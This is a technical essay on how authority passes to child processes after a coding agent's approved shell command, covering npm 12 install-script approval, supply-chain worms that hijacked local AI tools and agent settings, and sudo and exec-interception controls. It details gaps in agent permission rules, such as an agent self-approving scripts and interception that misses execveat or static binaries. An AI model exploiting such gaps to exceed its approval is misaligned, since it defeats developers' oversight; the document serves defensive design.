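# Authority inherited by child processes after an agent's approved command

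## How a child process comes by its authority

An AI coding agent is a language model that does programming work by calling tools. One of those tools is usually a shell, which runs text commands. The model writes the command, and a separate program called the harness runs it, first asking for approval if its settings require it. Approval may come from the developer, a written rule or another model.

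An approval usually covers one command line, but that line rarely runs just one program. A build command starts a compiler, a test command starts a test runner, and these start further programs. On an ordinary Unix system, each of them can do everything the developer's account can do, whether or not the approver intended that. How much a single approval should allow these programs to do is an old question in operating-system design, and it now comes up many times a day with coding agents.

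### Fork and exec

On Unix systems such as Linux and macOS, a running program is called a process. A process starts another program with two system calls, made one after the other. A system call is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system.

Fork creates a second process, the child, which the Linux manual's *fork(2)* page describes as an exact duplicate of its parent apart from a list of differences. The child has its own process number, its CPU-time counters start from zero, and it does not inherit timers or memory locks. The only permission on the list is for direct access to hardware ports, which few programs use. User identity is not on the list, so the child runs as the same user as its parent.

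Exec then loads a different program into the child. The process itself stays the same, so Ubuntu's *execve* page warns against describing this as executing a new process. The process keeps all its attributes apart from another list of exceptions, which again does not include the real user and group identities. A child therefore ends up with most of what its parent had because neither step took it away, not because anyone decided that the child should have it.

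The user identity matters most. When a process tries to open a file by name, the kernel compares the process's user account with the file's access settings. The program's name and purpose normally don't affect the result.

A child process also receives environment variables, which are name-and-value strings that each process carries. A parent can choose which strings to pass on, but in the common forms of the exec call the new program receives the caller's own set, as the Linux manual's *exec(3p)* page specifies. Developers often keep credentials there, such as a token for publishing packages or a key to a cloud account. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, treats these strings as sensitive. According to its documentation, the agent may list running processes without a prompt, but not with an option that could print their environment variables.

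The child also receives its parent's open files. A process refers to each open file or connection by a small number called a file descriptor. Fork copies the descriptors, and exec leaves them open unless the program has marked them for closing, so a child can read from a file that it could not have opened by name.

A child process also inherits its parent's working directory and can inherit its sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system enforces on a process. Anthropic's Claude Code relies on this to apply a sandboxed command's limits to its child processes.

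The one exception is a program file with the set-user-ID bit set. When a process runs such a file, exec switches the process to the identity of the file's owner, which may give the child permissions that its parent lacked. A process can prevent this by setting the no_new_privs attribute beforehand.

*A fork() in the road* (Baumann, Appavoo and colleagues, 2019) traces the fork call to Project Genie, an earlier time-sharing system whose version let the parent specify the new child's memory and machine state. Unix kept the name but dropped that flexibility. This history concerns memory more than access rights, but it shows that copying everything from the parent was one design among several.

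### An example: npm install, then npm test

Suppose a developer is working on a web shop in JavaScript. The project uses npm, a package manager that downloads the libraries a project depends on and also runs the project's own scripts. The developer's home directory holds the project, some unrelated documents and a private key for logging in to servers. An environment variable holds a token for the package registry. The agent asks to run "npm install", and the developer approves. A minute later it asks to run "npm test", and the developer approves that too.

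One of the libraries is partly written in C. Its package includes an install hook, a script that the package manager runs during installation, and this hook calls a compiler. In this example, the hook runs without separate approval and there is no sandbox.

According to npm's documentation, "npm test" runs whatever command is listed under "test" in the scripts section of the project's package file, by default through another shell, so the program that runs the tests isn't named in the command itself. Debian's manual page for npm adds that scripts run with an extended search path, which lets them start programs from the installed packages by name alone. The test runner is one of those programs, so the second approved command runs code that the first one installed.

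```
harness
└── shell
    ├── npm install                  (approved)
    │   └── shell: install hook of one package
    │       └── compiler
    └── npm test                     (approved)
        └── shell: the project's test script
            └── test runner
                └── worker processes
```

Each process in the table can reach everything in its row. "Needed" means the process's job requires that access, and "reachable" means it doesn't.

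| Process | Project files | Rest of the home directory | Registry token | Network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| npm install | needed | needed (cache and settings) | needed for private packages | needed |
| Install hook | needed (its own package) | reachable | reachable | reachable |
| Compiler | needed (its own package) | reachable | reachable | reachable |
| npm test | needed | needed (settings) | reachable | reachable |
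| Test runner | needed | reachable | reachable | reachable |
| Worker processes | needed | reachable | reachable | reachable |

The compiler needs only the source files of one package and somewhere to put its output. With every component working as documented, it can also read the login key, overwrite the documents and use the token to publish packages in the developer's name.

### Permission, authority and capability

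The table leaves out what a process can do through other programs. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro therefore distinguish permission from authority. Permission covers what a program may do directly to the objects it can access, while authority covers every effect it can cause, directly or through other programs. In their example, a program named Bob has no permission to read the password file but has the authority to read it, because a program named Alice, which does have permission, sends Bob copies of the text.

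The distinction between permission and authority matters in a process tree. Suppose the test runner loses network access but can still write to the project directory. If an unrestricted process later runs a file from that directory, the test runner can send data over the network through that process. A list of the test runner's permissions would not show this, because its authority also depends on how other programs behave. Miller and Shapiro point out that an analysis of permissions alone can give a safe "no" but otherwise only a "maybe". *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) proposes formal definitions of both terms, with separate bounds for what a program can do now and what it may come to do.

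Nearly all the authority in the npm example is ambient, a term Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) use in *Capability Myths Demolished* for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. Their example is the Unix call that opens a file. The caller gives the file's name but no credential, and the request succeeds or fails depending on the account the caller runs under. The install hook therefore needs only the names of the developer's documents to open them.

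A capability is an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and carries the right to use it, so a program without the reference cannot request the resource. Miller and Shapiro illustrate the difference between passing names and passing references with two Unix commands that copy a file. In "cp foo.txt bar.txt", the shell passes two names, and cp has to open the files itself, so it needs access to all the user's files. In "cat < foo.txt > bar.txt", the shell opens both files and passes two descriptors. The cat program also runs with all the user's authority, but it needs only the two descriptors to make the copy. Miller and colleagues call file descriptors nearly equivalent to capabilities.

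The holder of a capability can pass on a weaker one, such as a reference that allows reading a file but not writing to it. This is called attenuation. The npm tree lacks it, but the systems Capsicum and SHILL provide it by giving a child process only chosen resources.

In 2003, Miller and colleagues concluded that Unix users could not start a program with only the part of their authority that it needed, because Unix relied on access lists. A file's access list has to name the parties that may use the file, and processes come and go too quickly to be named, so the lists name accounts. That was a fair description at the time. Sandboxes have since made it possible to start a child process with less authority, although someone still has to specify how much.

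### Hardy's compiler

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a well-known case of misused authority from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers ran a compiler kept in a system directory, and they could name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare had also instrumented the compiler to collect statistics on the use of language features. The statistics file was in the same directory, so the company gave the compiler permission to write there.

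The compiler had permission to write to the directory that held the billing records. When a customer gave the billing file's name as the destination for debugging output, the compiler passed the name to the operating system. The system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the customer who started it and the licence, and could not specify which to use for a given write. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two. Some applications soon needed more than two sources of authority, and the rule for opening a file had grown to fourteen logical operators by the last time Hardy wrote it down. With capabilities, the customer would have given the compiler a reference to an output file, and the compiler would have held a separate reference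 to the statistics file. A customer without a reference to the billing file could not have directed the compiler to write to it.

Most of this does not apply to the compiler in the npm tree. Its authority comes only from the developer's account, and it has no authority that the shell above it lacks. An attacker would gain little by tricking it, because the install hook that calls it can already do the same things.

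Hardy's "The Confused Deputy" mentions in passing a problem that also applies to approved build commands. A customer who runs the compiler yields their own authority to it, which Hardy calls the tool of Trojan horses and the companion problem to the confused deputy. Similarly, when a developer approves a build command, each program in the process tree starts with the developer's full authority. The people who wrote the program have already decided how it will use that authority, so the problem can arise without any program being confused.

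The deputy problem arises again when a build tool has a right that the agent lacks. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) describes a real case in which a research group runs a coding agent on a fluid-flow solver, part of which is the group's unpublished or licensed work. The compiler must read those files to build the solver. The agent must not read them, because whatever it reads goes into a transcript that leaves the machine. But the compiler is a child of the agent's shell and runs under the same account. If the compiler is exempted from the ban, it becomes a deputy in Hardy's full sense, with a privilege of its own and a caller that chooses its arguments. Roy concludes that the exemption must not pass to programs that the compiler starts, and that the agent must not be able to obtain it merely by starting the compiler. Nothing Roy surveyed meets the second requirement.

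The agent arguably fits the role of deputy better than any process it launches. It acts with the developer's authority, and text from strangers in project files or tool output can redirect it.

### The gap between approval and authority

A little notation makes the problem easier to state. Let A(p) be everything that process p can bring about, in the wide sense of authority. Let S be what the approver meant to allow by approving a command, and let T be the set of processes that the command sets going, descendants included. The gap is whatever some process in T can bring about that lies outside S:

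gap = (union of A(p) over all p in T) − S

By default, a child process inherits all of its parent's authority, so A(child) = A(parent). Every process in the tree therefore has the authority of the agent's shell, and the gap is A(shell) − S regardless of how deep the tree goes or how many processes it holds. As the tree grows, however, more people's code can act within the gap. In the npm example, these people include the developers of npm, the package with the install hook, the compiler, the test runner and everything the test runner loads.

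The equation is approximate. A parent may close a descriptor or drop a variable before exec, leaving the child with slightly less authority, and a set-user-ID program may end up with more. Attenuation means making A(child) a proper subset of A(parent). This can fail in practice, as in the test-runner case above, where the child loses a permission but keeps the authority because a process outside the restriction will act for it.

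S is the more difficult term because it exists only in the approver's mind, if it exists at all. A developer who approves "npm install" surely means to let npm write to the project's package folder, but not to let a library read the login key. Many developers would not have decided whether the approval covers running a compiler until someone asked them. S also applies to one command at a time, while a command's effects persist. For example, "npm test" runs, under a second approval, the files that "npm install" wrote under the first.

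### What a rule on the command text governs

Before Claude Code runs the tests, it shows the developer the description "Run the test suite", the command "npm test" and a choice of answers. One answer approves the command and stops further prompts for commands of the form "npm test *". According to Anthropic's documentation, this answer saves a rule that matches the text of the command and applies to future sessions anywhere in the same repository.

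After the approval, the harness passes the command text to a shell, and the approval rule plays no further part. The shell forks, the child becomes npm, npm starts another shell, and so on down the tree. From then on, the kernel checks each attempt to open a file against the account's permissions and any sandbox restrictions. The difficulty, according to Roy, is that the command names a program, and a file is named only when a process tries to open it. There may be no file name to look at when the command is approved.

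Anthropic's documentation says that a rule on shell commands "isn't a security boundary around the program". The lecture slides in UT Austin's *Permissions and sandboxing* likewise say, "Tool-layer rules govern tool calls, not the processes they start". For example, a rule against reading a certain file applies to the agent's own file tools and to the shell commands that Claude Code recognises as file commands. It does not apply to a Python or JavaScript program that opens the file itself, such as a test runner.

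The Claude Code harness improves on naive matching. It splits compound commands so that a rule for one part does not let another part through. It does not let a general saved rule approve commands run under certain launcher programs. It asks for approval before running a command that changes directory and then runs git, because git can execute scripts it finds in the new directory. Each of these precautions depends on someone knowing in advance that a particular program starts others, and on the relevant words being in the command.

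The package file defines what "npm test" runs. A careful approver could read it, but the agent may edit the file between runs, and a saved approval rule matches both runs. Even careful reading may not help with "npm install", because much of the code is downloaded after approval. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which proposes approving agents' commands by their consequences, therefore assumes that scripts, build files and binaries may do more than their names or the command text suggest.

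Longer lists of forbidden text are a poor remedy. Roy revised one such list for five weeks, and it grew from 14 rules to 586 while the two protected paths stayed the same. A build recipe that the rules allowed could still read the protected files. Text rules do catch accidents and give a person a moment to stop an obviously wrong command, but they act before the process tree exists and cannot limit what the tree does.

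The slides from UT Austin split any permission system into two settings, what the agent can touch and when it must ask. For descendants of an approved command, it also helps to ask who decides, when, about what, and for how long the decision holds. In the npm example without a sandbox, the developer approves a line of text before anything starts. That approval holds for one run, or for every later session in the repository if the developer chose not to be asked again. Nobody separately approves the install hook, the compiler or the test runner. For as long as they run, the kernel allows or denies each of their requests based only on the user account. They can outlast the command, because Linux does not by default stop a child when its parent ends. A worker process left in the background therefore keeps the developer's authority after "npm test" has finished.

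## Npm 12: separate approval for package install scripts

Until July 2026, a developer who approved "npm install" also approved every install hook in the packages it downloaded. Npm 12 changed the default so that a dependency's hook runs only if the project has approved it separately. Some child processes of an approved install command therefore need separate approval.

### What "npm install" used to run

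The command first identified the packages named in the project's package file, the packages those depended on, and so on. The list gets long; *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) cites an average of 79 third-party packages that a single package implicitly trusts.

Npm then downloaded the packages, unpacked them into the project's package folder and ran their hooks. A package could supply three hooks, called preinstall, install and postinstall, and npm ran them in that order. Each was a shell command that could start any program on the machine. Hooks from indirect dependencies, which the developer may never have heard of, ran in the same way as hooks from packages the developer had picked.

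A package partly written in C usually includes a file named binding.gyp, with instructions for compiling it. According to npm's documentation, if npm found that file and the package defined no install or preinstall script, npm compiled the package by default. When a project took a dependency directly from a git repository instead of the npm registry, npm ran the package's prepare script, which typically builds the package from source. All of these processes ran with the developer's full authority.

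Developers could already block install scripts with `--ignore-scripts`, but the option disabled every script, including the project's own, and packages that had to compile something stopped working. GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (GitHub owns npm) describes how a git dependency could also bypass the option by carrying npm settings that replaced the git program, which let code from the dependency run during installation.

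*Package install scripts vulnerability*, an earlier npm notice about the possibility of a self-spreading worm, concluded that the usefulness of install scripts outweighed the risk. It also warned that a malicious package could do harm once a developer imported it, even without an install script. The argument over npm 12 is largely about how much weight to give that warning.

### Few packages use hooks, but attackers like them

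*What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (2021) found install scripts in 2.2% of npm packages and searched those scripts for keywords drawn from 485 known malicious packages, such as the names of download tools and password files. The search flagged 74 packages, of which 11 were malicious. Npm's security staff separately identified 10 of those 11. The other 63 were harmless, and such false positives are a common problem with keyword searches of scripts.

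Malicious packages use hooks far more than ordinary ones do. In *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020), a review of attacks across several package registries, 56% of the malicious packages started running their harmful code during installation, 43% did so when a program called the package's code, and 1% used the package's test routines. The two studies don't cover the same set of packages, so their percentages don't give an exact ratio, but the difference is too large for that to matter much.

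When npm 12 came out, Socket, a security company that sells a tool for blocking harmful packages, wrote that almost every worm and credential stealer on npm since late 2025 had run at install time.

### The Nx compromise

Nx is a build tool for JavaScript projects with about six million installs a week. On August 26, 2025, attackers published malicious versions of several Nx packages, using a publishing token they had stolen from the project's automated build system. The malicious versions were available for four hours. Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity* gives the Nx team's account of the attack.

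The packages contained a postinstall script that searched the user's machine for sensitive data, tried to use locally installed AI tools such as Claude and Gemini, and uploaded what it found to a public GitHub repository. TAG Security's catalogue entry, *The Nx s1ngularity Attack Leading to Credentials Leak*, lists what the script looked for: GitHub tokens, npm keys, private login keys, environment variables, cryptocurrency wallets and the settings of AI tools. The stolen data ended up in more than 1,400 public repositories.

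Miller and Shapiro's distinction between permission and authority fits this case well, because a list of the files the script could open would not have shown what it could do through other programs. The script could read the files because it ran under the developer's account. It used GitHub's command-line program for the upload, so it could act on GitHub as the developer without handling a password. It could also use the AI tools, since an agent that can search files for its user can search them for a script too.

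The effects could also outlast the installation. Strumpflohner told affected users to check their shell start-up files for suspicious additions, which would run each time the user opened a new shell.

Nx had required reviews for code changes, but anyone holding the token could publish without a review. The team has since stopped using such tokens, and a maintainer must now manually approve each release with a second authentication factor. The malicious versions also lacked provenance, a signed record of where a package was built. The missing record helped the team work out what had happened, but npm installed the packages anyway.

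### From single attacks to worms

Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through postinstall scripts, appeared a month later. It stole package maintainers' tokens and used them to publish infected versions of more than 500 of their other packages, according to *Make install scripts opt-in*, npm's design proposal for the new default. *Package Manager Sandboxing* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that the worm also wrote a hook into Claude Code's settings file. The worm could then survive a cleaning of the package cache and run again with the agent's privileges. Approving one install led to code running in later agent sessions that nobody had connected with the install.

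In March 2026, attackers took over the account of the lead maintainer of Axios, a library with over 100 million weekly downloads. They added a dependency that the Axios code never imported and that existed only to run a postinstall hook.

In October, Trent (2026), in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*, described three of that year's campaigns as following the same loop. A developer installs a poisoned package, a preinstall or prepare script collects publishing credentials, and the worm republishes itself into every package those credentials reach. One of these campaigns, ChainDrop, began on August 4. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, counted more than 430 packages and listed credentials for npm, GitHub, Amazon's cloud, Kubernetes, Stripe and Slack among the worm's targets. On the same day, TechRadar's *New ChainDrop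 worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* reported more than 1,300. Unlike the Nx packages, the first ChainDrop packages had valid provenance, because the attackers used the project's real release process.

ChainDrop started about four weeks after npm 12 came out. The new default protected only users who had upgraded, and npm 11 still ran the hooks.

### What changed in July 2026

GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced the release and its three new defaults. Npm no longer runs dependencies' install scripts, or fetches dependencies from git repositories or other web addresses, unless someone has allowed it. The git restriction closes the hole in --ignore-scripts. GitHub's earlier announcement (2026) specifies that the script block includes implicit compilation and the prepare scripts of git, file and link dependencies. The settings for installing from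 local files and folders are unchanged.

| Code or source | npm 11 | npm 12 by default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Install hooks of dependencies | runs | skipped |
| Implicit compilation of dependencies | runs | skipped |
| Prepare scripts of git, file and link dependencies | runs | skipped |
| Packages from git or other web addresses | fetched | refused |
| The project's own install scripts | runs | runs |
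| "npm test" and other scripts a user starts | runs | runs |
| Package code that a program imports | runs | runs |

The proposal did not cover the last three rows, on the reasoning that developers control their project's own scripts and users explicitly ask for "npm test". That is reasonable for a person typing the commands, but weaker when an agent has just downloaded the project from a stranger, because the package file is then as unfamiliar as any dependency.

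### How a project approves a script

In the web shop example, "npm install" under npm 12 downloads the library partly written in C, skips its hook, and then lists the packages whose scripts it skipped. The developer can print the list again with "npm approve-scripts --allow-scripts-pending" and approve the library by giving its name to "npm approve-scripts". Npm records the decision in the allowScripts field of the project's package file. Running "npm rebuild" then executes the hook, which calls the compiler. Other developers on the project get the same decision when they download the package file.

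The field has three possible states for each package. An entry marked true lets the package's scripts run. An entry marked false means someone has refused them, and approving all remaining packages at once will not override that refusal. If there is no entry, nobody has decided, and npm 12 also skips the scripts. A stricter setting makes the whole installation fail if any package with scripts is still undecided.

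Npm ties an approval to one version by default. If the developer approves version 1.2.3 of a package, the hook in version 1.2.4 does not run. The proposal rules out version ranges because a range would approve future versions that nobody has reviewed. Denials always cover every version because, according to npm's documentation, a denial for one version would silently allow the scripts of any other.

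Package names are a poor basis for approval because a project can install one package under another's name, and a package can state a false name in its own package file. If npm matched approvals against either of these names, a malicious package could use the approval given to a trusted one. The proposal therefore requires npm to compare each approval with the lockfile, which records where npm obtained each package. It also makes npm ignore any allowScripts field inside a dependency, so a package cannot use that field to approve its own scripts.

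The version rule doesn't apply when a lockfile leaves out the address a package came from, because npm then cannot verify the version. The command instead approves the package by name and prints a warning, according to npm's documentation.

The approver sees little of what an install script will do. Chainguard's *How to Prepare for and Migrate to npm v12* gives a sample warning that names the image-processing package sharp and shows its install script as "node install/check". This identifies the file that will run, but the developer has to open that file, and whatever it loads, to learn what the script does. The approval therefore has the same weakness as approval of a shell command, although it is limited to one package at one version.

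A coding agent can approve install scripts itself, either by running "npm approve-scripts --all" or by editing the field in the package file, which agents edit all the time. Nothing in npm's documentation requires a person to run the command. When a package doesn't work after installation, approving its scripts is an obvious next step for the agent, and if the harness has a saved rule allowing npm commands, the agent can do so without anyone seeing a prompt. A team that wants a person to decide has to protect both the command and the field.

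Even when a person makes the decision, they may make it quickly. Nesbitt quotes Anthropic's figure that users approve about 93% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts presumably concern harmless commands, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. But people are unlikely to read a long list of unfamiliar packages closely when they have the option to approve them all.

### What breaks

The change mainly affects packages that compile native code during installation. They install without an error, then fail when a program needs the missing part. In a blog post on the release, Robert expects the block on implicit compilation to break automated builds of projects with native modules. The problem is smaller than it would have been a few years ago because many popular packages, including esbuild, Rollup and sharp, now distribute precompiled files for each platform. The proposal describes packages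 that still require install scripts as a small and shrinking minority.

Some packages include copies of other packages in their own download. npm has no independent record of where those copies came from, and it blocks their install scripts. The proposal provided no way to approve these scripts and left a safe method for later.

Version pinning causes breakage more slowly, because each package update no longer matches the old approval and npm skips the script until someone approves it again. ApostropheCMS, which makes a content management system, calls the pinned default a trap for long-lived projects and recommends approving packages by name if developers plan to keep updating them.

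That advice is convenient, but it gives up a good part of the protection. The attackers in the Nx case published new versions of a package that people already trusted. A project that had approved Nx by name would have run the malicious hook, while one that had approved only an earlier version would have skipped it until someone re-approved the package. Re-approval takes one command, which also moves the pin to the new version, so pinning helps only if somebody looks at the script or waits a while before running that command, and with Nx a wait of four hours would have been enough.

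### Pnpm's earlier default

Npm was late to block dependencies' install scripts by default. Pnpm, another JavaScript package manager, has done so since version 10 in January 2025, and npm's proposal copies much of its design, including the choice between allowed, denied and undecided. Yarn made the same change in 2020. Deno has blocked the scripts since it first supported npm packages. Bun blocks them too, but exempts about 400 packages that its developers chose. Users don't have to approve those packages themselves, but if one were compromised, it would affect every Bun user who installed it.

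Users of these tools have gone without automatic install hooks for some time, which answers the old objection that too much software depends on install scripts. Their experience is weaker evidence of whether people make good approval decisions.

According to Robert, pnpm has also waited 24 hours by default before installing a newly published version since April 2026. This delay would have kept out the malicious Nx versions, and it requires no judgement. Unlike the block on hooks, it also covers code that runs only when a program imports it. But it depends on somebody else finding the problem within that time.

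### How much the second approval limits

In the earlier notation, npm 12 removes processes from T, the set of processes a command starts. It does not change A(p), what each remaining process can bring about. Once the developer approves the C library's hook, the hook and the compiler can bring about everything they could before, and the developer cannot limit the approval to compiling.

The proposal acknowledges this and adopts the simpler measure. It describes restricting the files and network that a hook can reach as worth exploring separately, but harder and more likely to break existing packages. It adds that the two measures could coexist.

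They also disputed the common objection that blocking hooks is pointless because the developer will run the package's code anyway, replying that this often doesn't happen. A build machine may install hundreds of packages and only bundle them into a website, without running them. If a developer mistypes a package name, the wrong package's hook runs before they can notice the mistake. With hooks blocked, that package does nothing until a program imports it. Some organisations run "npm install" automatically on code that outsiders submit. The Axios attack also supports their reply, because no program ever imported the dependency that carried the hook.

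The objection is stronger for a coding agent, which usually installs packages to use them and often runs the tests straight afterwards. In the web shop, blocking the hook delays the packages' code by a minute, until "npm test" loads the same packages. Beyond that, it helps only with packages that the tests never load. The developer has to approve "npm test" separately, but is thinking about tests when doing so.

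Attackers can also adapt. Ruby's package system had no comparable install step, but attackers still targeted it. All the malicious Ruby packages reviewed in *Backstabber's Knife Collection* ran their code when a program used them.

Two reports from September 2026 describe the same approach on npm. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) concerns a package that imitated a legitimate data-structure library and had no install hook. Its harmful code started when a program called the library's ordinary function for storing an entry. The package recorded millions of downloads before its removal. Checkmarx, the security company that analysed it, took it as a sign that attackers were responding to npm 12. That may be right, as GitHub announced the new default in June. But the package first appeared on June 18, before the release,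 and code that runs on import was common long before anyone proposed blocking hooks. Antipov (2026), in *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI* ("One worm took over npm and PyPI at once"), reports a worm that also started only when someone ran the code, and that spread through Python's package registry as well as npm.

OpenSourceMalware, a site that tracks malicious packages, called npm's changes good but "in part, theatre". The criticism seems harsh, since requiring approval would have stopped the Nx script and Shai-Hulud on any machine that had not approved the hooks. But it is a fair warning that blocking a package's hooks does not make the package safe.

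GitHub is also applying attenuation to npm credentials by reducing what a stolen token can do. Some npm tokens let a program publish without a second authentication factor, which helps automated builds but also helps worms spread. GitHub expects that, from around January 2027, these tokens will no longer be able to publish directly. They will still be able to read private packages and submit releases, but a release will become public only after a person approves it. If the web shop's registry token is of this kind, a hook or test runner that steals it will still have the developer's files but won't be able to publish packages in the developer's name without that approval.

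### Homebrew 7: fetching online, installing offline

Homebrew, a package manager for macOS and Linux, restricts the install process itself. Version 7, released on September 13, 2026, is splitting installation into two phases. Homebrew first downloads what it needs, with network access and writable caches. It then installs the package with no network access and read-only caches. It also keeps sandboxed builds out of the user's home directory by default. Nesbitt, a Homebrew maintainer, describes the design.

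Under such a split, the web shop's C library would be little affected, because the compiler does not need the network once the download has finished. A malicious hook could not read the login key in the home directory, and it would have no network connection to send out anything it did find. The developer would not have to decide first whether to trust the package.

Sandboxes of this kind have to account for helper programs outside them. Homebrew 7 fixed a sandbox escape through LaunchServices, the part of macOS that opens applications. The fix stops sandboxed processes from launching applications and connecting to other programs through two common channels.

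Homebrew is also phasing out the arbitrary Ruby code that its recipes can run after installation. The maintainers want recipe authors to replace this code with a fixed set of steps, which Homebrew delivers as signed data and interprets, and they plan to remove the old form by December 2027. Recipes will then be able to request only the operations that Homebrew offers.

According to the release notes, the sandbox mainly limits accidental damage and "cannot make untrusted software safe to run". Some vendors' installers still run outside it, and an application has the user's full privileges once installed. Against malicious third-party recipes, the maintainers rely first on a rule that Homebrew (2026) introduced in version 6 in June. Users must explicitly trust a third-party collection of recipes before Homebrew runs any code from it.

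The official collections have a further safeguard that npm lacks. Homebrew's *Software Supply Chain Security* says that a Homebrew maintainer reviews every change to them and that a program's developers cannot publish there directly. Anyone with an account can publish a package on npm, so the same sandbox would face more hostile code there than in Homebrew's official collections.

Few package managers confine installation by default. One in Nesbitt's survey that does is opam, OCaml's package manager, which has done so since 2018. It downloads packages first, then builds them without network access and lets them write only to the build directory. It has no sandbox on Windows. Swift's package manager confines the evaluation of package files on macOS but not on Linux. Nix has isolated its Linux builds by default since 2019, mainly to make them reproducible. According to one of Nix's own security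 advisories, this isolation is not primarily a security mechanism.

Pnpm may combine approval and sandboxing. In August 2026 its lead maintainer opened a proposal to run dependency scripts in the same kinds of operating-system sandbox that coding agents use. An approved script would then run with less than the developer's full authority.

Even then, Nesbitt points out, nobody checks the files that a confined installation produces, whichever method a package manager uses. In the web shop, a sandboxed hook must be able to write to its own package folder to deliver the compiled library. If it writes something harmful there, the test runner will load it a minute later, outside the installation sandbox and with access to the login key.

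## Sudo and AppArmor: rules for what an approved program may start

Npm 12 requires a separate decision about one kind of child process, the install hook. Unix administrators face the same problem with programs of every kind. They often want to let someone do one privileged job without giving that person the root account, which can read and change nearly everything on the machine. They usually use sudo, which runs a command under another account, root by default, if a rule in a file named sudoers allows it. Each rule specifies who may run which commands, on which machines and under which accounts.

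The approved program runs as root, and the programs it starts normally do too. Editors, mail programs and pagers, which display long text, often let users start other programs, so a rule that approves one of them can in effect approve every program. The install hook in the web shop had no more authority than the developer who ran npm, but a program started through sudo has more authority than its user, who may be trying to misuse the program. A coding agent is in a similar position to that user, because it proposes the command and can influence what the command does next.

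Sudo withholds some of what a child process would normally inherit. By default it gives the command a new, minimal set of environment variables and closes every open file except standard input, output and error. A registry token in the developer's environment does not reach the command unless the administrator has chosen to keep that variable. But the command still runs as root, and its children inherit root privileges.

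Arch Linux's *SUDOERS(5)*, the current manual for the rules file, describes four ways to deal with this. The simplest is to approve only programs that can't start others, but this is often unworkable because so many programs can. The other three take effect when the approved program tries to start another.

### Forbidding, checking and recording

An administrator can add the NOEXEC tag to a rule, which stops the approved program from starting any other program. On Linux, sudo does this with seccomp, a kernel feature that filters a process's system calls. On Solaris, it uses the system's privilege controls. On most other systems, it sets an environment variable that makes the program load a particular shared library first, and this library replaces the standard functions for starting programs. This preloading doesn't work on statically linked programs, which contain their own copies of those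 functions and don't load the library.

NOEXEC suits a pager, which can work without starting other programs, but it would break a build, because npm and make do most of their work by starting them. In the earlier notation, NOEXEC reduces T to the approved program but leaves A(p) unchanged, so that program can still do anything root can do.

The INTERCEPT tag lets the approved program start others, but sudo first checks each one against the rules. Sudo (2021) introduced it in version 1.9.8 as a step beyond logging. It has two implementations:

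- **Preloading** works as it does for NOEXEC, except that the replacement functions contact sudo for a decision. It misses statically linked programs. Set-user-ID programs would ignore the library too, so sudo refuses to run them in this mode by default.
- **Tracing** is the default on Linux systems that support it. Sudo uses ptrace, a facility for stopping and inspecting another process, to catch the exec system call itself. This covers statically linked programs, but it misses a variant of the call named execveat. Debuggers and other programs that need ptrace for themselves stop working.

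Sudo checks an intercepted program as if the user had run it directly through sudo, regardless of which program started it. If a rule lets a user run every command in intercept mode, the check blocks nothing and only produces a log. If a build tool needs to run a compiler, the administrator must also let the user run that compiler directly as root.

A program may also be able to change a new program's arguments after sudo approves them but before the new program starts. Since version 1.9.12, the tracing method has guarded against this by stopping the process after exec has finished but before the new program runs. Sudo then compares the new program's path, arguments and environment with what it approved, and kills the process if they differ. The preloading method lacks this protection.

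Sudo's intercept_authenticate option also limits how long an approval lasts. After a user enters a password, sudo normally accepts further commands for five minutes without asking again. With the option on, the user must enter the password again to start a program from inside an approved shell once that time has passed.

The third setting, log_subcmds, records each program that the approved program starts but doesn't block any of them. It uses the same mechanism as INTERCEPT, so it misses the same programs. If sudo is also recording the session's output, each log entry includes the point in the recording where the program started, so an administrator can replay what happened. The setting is off by default.

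INTERCEPT and log_subcmds apply only when a program starts another program. They don't cover a shell's built-in commands, which run inside the shell, or the files a shell reads and writes directly. Arch Linux's sudoers manual warns that restricting shell escapes "is not a panacea", since a program running as root can overwrite files in ways that lead to more privilege. It also warns against rules that allow everything except a few named programs, because a user can run a copy of a forbidden program under another name.

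For editing files, the manual recommends sudoedit. Sudo makes a temporary copy of the protected file, the editor works on the copy with the user's ordinary permissions, and sudo then updates the original. Any program the editor starts also has only the user's permissions, so nobody has to check it. This resembles Miller and Shapiro's cat example, in which the shell opens the files and passes them to cat, which needs no other access. Sudoedit works because editing a file is a narrow task with one obvious output, which is rarely true of a build.

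### Checking at exec in a coding agent

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally applies its rules to the command text. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, Codex compares the beginning of a command with a list of patterns. It splits a simple chain of commands and judges each part separately. If a script uses variables, wildcards or redirection, Codex treats the whole script as a single command.

OpenAI has also published an experimental shell for Codex that makes the decision later. According to the README on Socket's *@openai/codex-shell-tool-mcp* page, the shell is a modified version of Bash that intercepts each exec call and lets a separate server allow it, refuse it or refer it to a person. This allows the server to base its decision on the exact program that will run. The text "ls" could refer to the standard program for listing files, another program of the same name or an alias, but the shell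 has resolved it to a full path by the time of the exec call.

Unlike in sudo's INTERCEPT, a program that matches an "allow" rule here runs outside the sandbox, while one that matches no rule still runs, but inside it. An "allow" rule for npm would therefore lift the sandbox's limits from npm and presumably from everything it starts. Because the check is part of Bash, it would not cover a compiler that a build tool starts without going through that shell. This matters less inside the sandbox, where the limits still apply to the compiler, than outside it, where the compiler would have the full authority of the developer's account.

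### AppArmor's four choices at exec

AppArmor, a security system in the Linux kernel, can set different limits for each program in a process tree. An administrator writes a profile for a program, listing the files it may use, the network access it is allowed and the programs it may start. The kernel applies the profile on top of the account's ordinary permissions and normally refuses anything the profile doesn't list.

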